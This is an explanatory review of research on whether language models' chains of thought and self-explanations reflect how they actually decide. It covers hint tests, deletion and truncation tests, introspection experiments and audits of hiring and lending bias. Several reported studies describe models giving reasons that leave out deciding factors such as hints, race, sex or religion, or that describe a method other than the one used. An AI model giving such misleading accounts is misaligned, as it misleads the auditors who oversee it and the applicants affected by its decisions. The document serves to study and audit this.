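A chain of thought could mention every influence and still play no part in producing the answer. To test for this, researchers edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. They call the share of removals that changed the answer "necessity".

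| | Necessity, film reviews | Necessity, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

They also gave the models each sentence of the written reasoning on its own. A single sentence recovered GPT-5.4's verdict on a film review 98.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for o4-mini. They conclude that reasoning is decorative in some models and genuine in others. Kimi-K2.5 doesn't fit either description. It solved 96% of the maths problems with written reasoning and 2% without, so it needed to write something, but hardly any single sentence mattered.

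Low necessity does not prove that a model ignores its reasoning. If five sentences each point out that a review is hostile, removing one leaves four that support the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty found evidence of this when they wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Necessity for Claude Opus rose from 3% to 35%.

The high figures also need careful interpretation. Removing one sentence changed o4-mini's verdict on a review nearly nine times in ten, which is odd because the verdict can only be positive or negative. The model may have been reacting to the gap in the text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) criticises such tests because the result depends on how a model interprets the altered reasoning, and because a model may be able to work out the missing step without writing it down.

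Their alternative is to cut the reasoning off after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. In the three open-weight models they tried, confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. On average, that sentence came nearer the middle of the chain of thought than the end, though in Gemma 4 it often came within the first quarter. Much of the later text appeared to recheck the answer but had almost no effect on it.

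Scalena and colleagues then corrupted a fifth of the numbers in one model's solutions to competition maths problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the errors came after the jump in confidence, and in 61% when they came before it. The early reasoning clearly mattered, but the team had kept only cases where reasoning greatly raised the model's confidence, so we can't tell from these results how often reasoning matters in general.

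Most of Basu and Chakraborty's models hardly needed any particular sentence, while Scalena's team found one that was decisive. These results differ partly because the studies used different models and tasks. Their methods also leave different text in place. If an early sentence works out that the total is 42 and three later ones repeat it, deleting only the early sentence leaves the answer in the later ones, while cutting the text off before the early sentence removes the repeats too.

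Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at how the steps depend on one another. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it, and estimate how much the model's prediction of that step also draws on the rest of the preceding text. Their measure is

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

where D₂ is the information that comes from the supporting steps and D₁ is the additional information from the other earlier steps. A chain of thought scores badly if, say, its fifth step claims to follow from the second but really depends on the fourth. Higher scores went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but had no consistent link with whether it was right. An auditor therefore can't treat a correct answer as evidence that the reasoning behind it was faithful.

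None of these methods detects an omitted hint. In the Mars example, deleting the argument about rocky planets might well change the answer back to carbon dioxide. The reasoning would then count as necessary, even though it never mentions the professor.

### The rate depends on who is counting

With thousands of chains of thought to check, researchers usually use software to decide which ones acknowledge the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) found that the choice of software has a large effect on the result. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases from the 12 models. A search for 38 telltale phrasings gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. Having a panel of three language models judge the cases that the search missed raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave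 69.7%.

The 12.9-point gap between the panel method and Sonnet hides much larger ones.

| Hint | Search plus panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorised information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader's scoring | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases, barely more than the 54% expected by chance given how often each finds an acknowledgement. In 883 cases only the panel method found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Sonnet did. Most of these disagreements are of the third kind in the Mars example, where the chain of thought mentions the professor but does not present the opinion as a reason.

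The choice of method can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's judgements. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by the panel method and 74.8% by Sonnet's judgements. Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1, using different prompts and a different judge. *Lie to Me* reports a range of 39.7% to 89.9% based on Sonnet's judgements, and the panel method would have given 37.1% to 98.9%.

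The right standard depends on the purpose. A bare mention is enough for an auditor who wants a list of factors to investigate, but not for a lender that wants to copy its reasons from a chain of thought into a refusal letter. A chain of thought that mentions the applicant's postcode, followed by a statement that it was set aside, would pass the phrase search even if the postcode caused the refusal.

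### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself, arguing that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A language model's answer comes from an enormous number of calculations across its network, and a few paragraphs of text can describe only some of them.

They support this with three experiments, mostly on small models. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced them with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had some effect on the answers even though it did not mention the hint. They also traced the hint's influence and found that part of it passed through the reasoning. In the Mars example, this would mean that the professor's opinion led the model to argue for nitrogen, and that this argument helped produce the answer.

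In the remaining experiment, they generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's hint, one model reached nearly 90% at k = 16, and the other two stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava reason that if the model can mention the hint when given more chances, the earlier omissions probably came from compression.

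The formula can easily produce such a rise. If 10 of 100 switched responses mention the hint, the figure is 10% for one response and 84% for sixteen. But an applicant gets one decision with one chain of thought, which in this example would not mention the hint nine times in ten. More attempts also barely helped when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer. A postcode in a data field is more like those hints than like a professor's stated opinion.

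The objection shows that an omission alone doesn't prove a chain of thought is a sham. The text may still be part of how the model reached its answer. But a person who wants to know why a lender refused a loan needs the deciding factor, and an explanation that leaves it out is inadequate, whether the omission came from compression or something else. US credit rules similarly forbid lenders to leave a principal factor out of the reasons they give.

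The two sides also disagree less in practice than it seems. If a chain of thought can be honest but incomplete, an auditor who finds no mention of a postcode in it has learned very little about whether the postcode affected the answer. The auditor still has to change the postcode and see whether the answer changes.

### When the provider shows only a summary

Most of these studies used open-weight models, whose chains of thought anyone can read in full. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces return only a summary of the reasoning, typically written by a cheaper model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary of a maths solution covered only how to format the answer.

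An outsider can still run a hint test on summaries of a model's reasoning, but cannot tell whether a missing acknowledgement was absent from the reasoning or dropped from the summary. Suppose a model's full reasoning acknowledges the hint in 80% of cases and the summaries keep half of those acknowledgements. The outsider would measure 40%, the same as for a model that acknowledges the hint in 40% of cases and whose summaries keep every acknowledgement. If the provider changes the program that writes the summaries, the measured rate can change even if the model does not. The outsider also cannot run tests that delete or cut off reasoning steps, because those tests require the steps themselves. At best, the outsider can ask the model to reason in its visible reply and test that text instead.

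System card results have the same problem, since nobody outside the company can reproduce them without the raw text. Davies and Bearman accept that providers have reasons to withhold it. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies. Some developers have already shared raw chains of thought on a small scale, under agreed terms, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

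## Do a model's explanations draw on knowledge of its own workings?

A chain of thought or self-explanation that leaves out a deciding factor can still contain useful information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by checking whether readers of a model's explanation got better at predicting its next decision. They tested 18 models, including several of the strongest available at the start of 2026.

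### Predicting the next decision

Each model answered questions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon quit, and explained its answers. For each case, the team then picked a similar one, usually a real case from the same dataset that differed in one or two facts. Five language models predicted how the original model would answer the second case, given both cases and its answer to the first. They did this for 7,000 pairs of cases, once without the explanation and once with it.

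The resulting measure is

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is how much the predictors' accuracy could still improve without explanations. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so they closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

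Every model's explanations improved predictions on average. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. It was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, so beyond a modest size, stronger models' explanations did not help more. The gain varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. On those dilemmas, the explanations of all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

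Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that a change in the case would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. Better predictors gained less. Explanations raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2%, closing about 23% of its gap to perfect accuracy, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B. The score therefore depends on the predictor as well as on the model that wrote the explanation.

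### Explanations that misled every predictor

For 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 responded similarly.

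Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading, but they counted every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Some of those predictors would have been wrong without it, so the explanation did not always cause the error. The explanations also did not generally seem to hide the influence of sex or race. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in sex, race or age, but were more common when they differed in education.

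### What another model could have written

A plausible explanation might help a predictor whatever its source, so the team replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped predictors more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, so explanations from models with no inside knowledge of GPT-5 gave nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

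The remaining advantage is small but consistent. The Gemma 3 models also had it, even though they don't write a chain of thought, so it does not come only from a model rereading one. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves that an outside observer of their behaviour lacks.

One of their examples suggests a more modest interpretation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the team increased the employee's education and length of service, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not, as a reader of their explanations would have expected. But a model that has learned to link short service with quitting will probably use that link both in its decision and in its explanation.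 It can do this without observing how it reached the particular answer.

Better prediction is also weak evidence of how a model reaches its decisions. Suppose a lending model's decisions depend on an applicant's age, but its explanation gives a short credit history as the reason. Older applicants tend to have longer credit histories, so in realistic cases a reader who believes the explanation will often predict the next decision correctly. Changing only the credit history would expose the error. The gain in prediction is also an average, so a refused applicant cannot use it to determine whether her own explanation is misleading.

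### Can a model name the change that would flip its decision?

A stricter test is to ask a model to write a counterfactual for its own decision. Suppose the refused woman earns £35,000, and the invented lender's language model approves applicants like her if they earn at least £50,000. If the model writes that it would have approved her at £90,000, that is true but of little use to her. If it writes £38,000, she may get a raise to that amount, apply again and be refused again.

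In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of failure in seven models. They built small datasets that contained every possible combination of two to four facts. One task was to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, which gave 80 × 24 = 1,920 combinations. The team had each model judge every combination, which showed exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to revise each case so that its answer would flip, and submitted the revised case in a fresh conversation.

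| Average across the seven models | Asked for any change that flips the answer | Asked for the smallest such change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer flipped (income task) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Found the smallest possible change (all three tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

With no limit on the size of the change, the models usually made much larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When the team asked for the smallest change, most models changed too little to alter their answers.

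Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the failures. One was that the models' answers were unstable, but when the team reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. The other was that models could not compare the sizes of different changes, but o3 did this perfectly in a separate test. A better clue is that DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the revised case in the 30 chains of thought the team read, and it often wrote as if another model would judge the case. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

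The models in that study are now well behind the best. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models do better, at least in two older families of open models. Ten models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each then tried to flip its own answer by editing the text as little as possible. Each doubling of a model's size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that succeeded.

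A model may not need to know much about itself to edit a text so that its own answer flips. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would flip almost any model's classification. The study did not check whether one model's edits worked equally well on another, and with free text it could not find the smallest possible edit. When the team asked models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the answer less often. Readers would probably have found these explanations more convincing, even though they were less faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues caution against treating even successful counterfactuals as direct access to a model's reasoning.

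### Comparing the explanation with the calculation

Researchers with white-box access can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

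Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. Someone who believed Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, so the explanation would do well on a prediction test despite describing the wrong method.

The same research found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in chains of thought. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations included the intermediate step that it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer.

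The failure to find a cosine calculation is weaker evidence than the addition example, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. The method is also too slow to check a lender's refusals, since understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

### Can a model predict itself?

The addition example shows that a model can lack an accurate description of its own method, but it may still have other knowledge about itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They asked models about answers the models had not yet given, such as whether the next number they would write in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of their reply would be. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

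Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training on examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Researchers then trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of another model, Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model and had trained on the same examples. When researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions about itself changed to match.

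Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict properties of its own answers by simulation, internally working out what it would answer and then identifying the property in question. This would let the model predict its answer, but would not reveal why it gives that answer. A lender's model with this ability could predict whether it would have approved the same application from another postcode, but an auditor with black-box access could find out by changing the postcode. Models also failed at these predictions when the answer depended on a long piece of writing, such as a story.

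Not every test of this kind finds evidence of self-knowledge. In a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Planting a thought

A direct way to test whether a model can report on its internal state is to change that state and ask. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models. To get a vector representing a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for the same question about other words. Lindsey then added the vector, at various strengths, to the model's activations during a different conversation, much as Cyberey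 and colleagues added a gender direction in their bias audit. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to name the concept correctly and report the injection before writing the injected word, because after writing the word it could have noticed the concept by reading its own reply.

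When concepts were injected at the best strength and location in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so the result was not just a general push towards agreement. In one failed trial, with the concept of the ocean injected, it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

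Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains a past decision. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as its own choice. Its account of its earlier behaviour therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the visible text. The account could also be wrong, since Lindsey had inserted the word even when the model accepted it as its own.

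Later work has supported part of this result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injections under many prompts, again without false alarms. They attribute the ability largely to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same while changing the activations at different positions, and located internal components that influence whether and where a model reports a change.

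Researchers disagree about what the models are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment in large open models. These models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably name the injected concept, and they tended to make up common, concrete concepts instead.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that Lindsey's design lacked, in which they injected nothing, but wrote a prompt that pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. The models may therefore have been reacting to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude Opus 4.1, because outsiders have no access to its activations, and it might have done better.

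Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to read their own activations. Researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. The model did well, but so did a simple classifier given only the words. When Singh and colleagues made the grouping arbitrary, so that a sentence's meaning no longer helped predict its group, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group.

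### Training models to report on themselves

If models mostly learn to explain themselves by imitating people, training them on facts about their own workings might improve their explanations. Results from such training are promising so far, but narrow.

Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using random importance weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have copied them from human explanations, and the experiment had strong controls against working them out from the question. The refused applicant needs this sort of knowledge about how much each fact counts. However, Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training and recalled them later, without monitoring the decision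 as they made it. Stored knowledge could still be useful to an auditor, but it might miss something unusual that affected a particular decision.

Training has had a larger measured effect on the detection of injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. The test concepts had not appeared in training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used this trained ability to check that its measurements worked, and again found nearly perfect detection.

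A trained model could do this by learning a shortcut. Singh and colleagues point out that a one-line program could report an alteration whenever the activations became unusually large, and often be right without representing anything about its own state. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) likewise warns that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the state in question. Detecting a concept that researchers injected is also very different from explaining why a postcode led to a refusal, and nobody in these studies trained a model to explain a real lending decision.

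Mayne and colleagues (2026) suggest rewarding models during training for explanations that help others predict the models' behavior. A model could earn that reward by describing its decisions more accurately or by making its decisions fit its explanations more closely. Either change would help people who have to deal with the model, but neither would require the model to describe its calculation accurately. Claude, for instance, could keep saying that it carries the 1 when it adds, because that description already predicts its answers.

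### Do models lack all access to the process?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, an argument they credit to Sarkar. A model produces an explanation like any other text, by predicting likely words, and it receives no separate record of how it produced the output it is explaining. On this view, a self-explanation is a justification composed after the fact and is unlikely to come from introspection.

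The addition example and the failed counterfactuals fit this argument well, but it is too strong as a general claim. A model that produces an explanation by predicting words can still use information about its earlier state, because each new word can depend on activations from earlier in the conversation, including those from when it gave its answer. The experiment with the word "bread" shows that these activations can affect what the model writes about its own behaviour. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o is also hard to explain if a model has no information about itself beyond what an outsider could learn from examples.

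Singh and colleagues make a narrower objection that fits the evidence better. They accept that injecting a concept tests something internal, but they argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent facts about its own states, such as that it guessed an answer. A model uses its activations when it classifies a review as hostile, but nobody would call that introspection. They compare the problem to findings, including Nisbett and Wilson's in 1977, that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Human self-reports are therefore a poor standard for judging whether a model's self-reports are reliable.

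An auditor can leave the philosophical question open. The evidence suggests that models have some knowledge of their own tendencies, which makes their explanations slightly more informative than an outside observer's. It also suggests that they are much less able to report what happened during a particular calculation. A refused applicant needs to know what happened in her own case, where the evidence for self-knowledge is weakest.

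Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that asking a model to explain itself can change its answer. A lender that requests a decision and a reason together may get different decisions from one that requests the decision alone, so an auditor should test the exact prompt that the lender uses. If the lender requests the reason in the same conversation as the decision, the model can at least draw on activations from when it made the decision. If the lender instead pastes the application and the refusal into a new request, the model computes new activations from different text and can do little more than suggest why someone might have refused the application.

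## What does outside testing find that a model's explanations leave out?

An auditor can run a paired test on a language model that writes out its reasoning, then read its reasoning for the decisions that flipped. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the name and pronouns on real résumés of IT workers, so that the same candidate appeared as Black or white and as a man or a woman. The model then decided whether to offer an interview.

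### Realistic hiring prompts

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for simple prompts. They then kept the instruction but added details a real employer might supply, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, the results favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

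The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose Black candidates than white ones, averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. The first two Claude figures are for Claude Sonnet 4 and the last two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Bare prompt | Details about Meta | Details, with reasoning | Details, with reasoning, top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
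| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The gap was smaller when models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, but for Claude and Gemini most of it came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Mistral Small, an open model, favoured Black candidates by 4 points under one wording of the instruction and 15 under another. An auditor who used only the bare prompt would have found little to report.

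Gaps in percentage points can look small when few candidates succeed. With one version of the instruction and the top-10% rule, GPT-4o chose about 6% of white candidates and 13% of Black candidates for interviews, so white candidates were about half as likely to be chosen.

Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture left gaps of similar size. The open models still favoured candidates from historically Black colleges when names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

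Reasoning can also make individual decisions less consistent. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested three open models on predicting income, reoffending and credit default. Changing only a person's sex or race flipped 1.7% of answers without reasoning and 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508. The gap between groups changed little, presumably because many of the new flips cancelled out. It rose in four of the nine combinations of model and task and fell in four. Any small edit can change a long chain of thought, so these flips alone do not prove that the models reasoned about sex or race.

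### What the reasoning contained

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender wherever the outcomes were biased, and also had GPT-4o read it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 in its trained reasoning mode, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped with the candidate's race or gender for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge either factor in any of those cases.

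In one pair, an IT specialist with a military background and about 20 years' experience appears as Tamika Williams (she/her) and as Todd Baker (he/him). In both chains of thought, Claude listed similar strengths and raised concerns about the résumé's format and the lack of private-sector experience. It concluded that Williams's skills were transferable and recommended an interview, but concluded that the same weaknesses might keep Baker out of the top tier and rejected him. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own.

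Some of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, but chance flips should favour each group about equally, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points.

Checking a model's reasoning for prejudiced content is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models' reasoning and output, and found correlations between the two that were mostly below 0.6. The reasoning of newer models also omits influences other than race and gender. When choosing between activities in one task in *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 leaned towards those it preferred. Its raw reasoning sometimes included a remark that the choice could not be truly random, but never any mention of the bias.

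### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks also changed the internals of four open models. Much as Cyberey and colleagues did for gender, they found the direction, u, in a model's activations that corresponds to race, using short invented scenarios about Black and white people. They then edited each activation v as the model read a résumé:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A second edit does the same for gender.

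When the prompt included the details about Meta, removing information about race cut Mistral Small's average racial gap from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 points in favour of white ones. Average gaps after the removal stayed below 2.5 points in every setting tested, including the one where college was the only clue to race. This is good evidence that the models had been using information about race.

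As a side effect, the edit made Gemma 3 12B choose more candidates overall, both white and Black. Before the edit, it chose about 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards, it chose about 67% of each group. An employer would need to test the edited model again before using it.

### An automated search for uncited factors

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors an auditor might not think of. They looked for unverbalized biases, factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its chain of thought does not cite as a reason. The method needs only black-box access, because the prompts ask the model to reason in its visible reply.

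Software first sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity. A language model reads three from each group and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader, along with edits that would add or remove each one. It never sees the tested model's decisions, so it cannot pick factors just because they happen to correlate with those decisions.

A second language model uses these edits to write two versions of each application. A third model checks a sample of up to 100 pairs per factor for unintended differences, and a factor stays in only if at least 75% of the sampled pairs have none. This check removed 42% of the factors. For example, edits meant to test whether longer résumés do better also added or removed achievements, and edits that replaced a community college with Harvard also changed the level of the degree.

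Next, the tested model decides on the original applications. The search drops any factor the model cites in more than 30% of cases, since that factor is not hidden. For each remaining factor, the model judges both versions of the applications, and McNemar's test checks whether the decisions that changed favour one version.

To limit false alarms, Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors. With 100 factors, each needs a p-value below 0.0005 to count. The earlier invented example, with 60 flips in one direction and 30 in the other, has a p-value of about 0.0016, so it would not count.

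The search starts with about 200 pairs per factor and adds more in stages. It can stop early if the evidence is overwhelming, but checking repeatedly makes a false positive more likely, so the early thresholds are much stricter. With 100 factors, a result based on half the applications needs a p-value below about one in a million. The search also drops any factor that has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. These rules reduce the testing needed by about a third.

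Finally, a language model checks whether the reasoning for both versions of each flipped pair cites the factor as a reason. If the reasoning does so in more than 30% of flipped pairs, the method drops the factor. Any significant factor that remains counts as an unverbalized bias.

### What the search found in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects that ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Some of these are the same bias tested in different ways, such as by changing a candidate's pronouns or first name, so there are fewer than 52 distinct biases. The table shows how many of the seven models had each kind of bias.

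| Uncited influence | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Favoured racial or ethnic minorities | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Favoured minority religions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Favoured fluent English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Favoured formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Favoured Spanish speakers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A zero may mean that the factor had no effect, that the model cited it openly, or that the search did not test it.

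Claude Sonnet 4 showed religious bias, approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The two versions of each application differed by one sentence about religious affiliation. In one pair, Claude treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Claude cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

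Claude also approved ethnic minority applicants 6.0 points more often. In one pair of applications, a janitor from Dayton reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", flagged possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan.

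Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of these flipped cases. Some decisions would have flipped by chance, so even completely honest reasoning would not have cited ethnicity every time. The published p-value implies about 150 flips in 1,490 pairs, with roughly 120 favouring the minority version and 30 favouring the other. If chance flips were split evenly, chance would account for about 60 of the 150 and ethnicity for about 90. Claude would then have cited ethnicity in about 60% of flipped cases if its reasoning had been completely honest.

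All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. But in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of human employers, applicants with white-sounding names got more callbacks. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to avoid discriminating against disadvantaged groups and overcorrected. They did not test this, which would require comparing models before and after that training. Whatever the cause, auditors should test for effects in both directions.

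### Factors that the models did cite

The models openly cited most of the factors in the search. Without Grok 4.1 Fast, which behaved differently, there were six models and 321 factors, or 1,926 model-factor combinations.

| Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Cited in more than 30% of ordinary decisions, so not tested further | 875 (45%) |
| Cited in more than 30% of flipped cases | 679 (35%) |
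| No significant effect | 323 (17%) |
| Unverbalized bias | 49 (3%) |

The paper describes the 679 as significant effects. But its method drops a factor as soon as it exceeds the 30% limit, often after the first 200 pairs, so some of them may never have passed the full significance test.

The effects mentioned in models' reasoning could be much larger than those left out. In hiring, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and the reasoning mentioned location in every case where the decision flipped. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the reasoning usually mentioned that too. But good English was an unverbalized bias in three models' loan decisions, so an auditor cannot assume that a factor mentioned in the reasoning for one task will also be mentioned in another.

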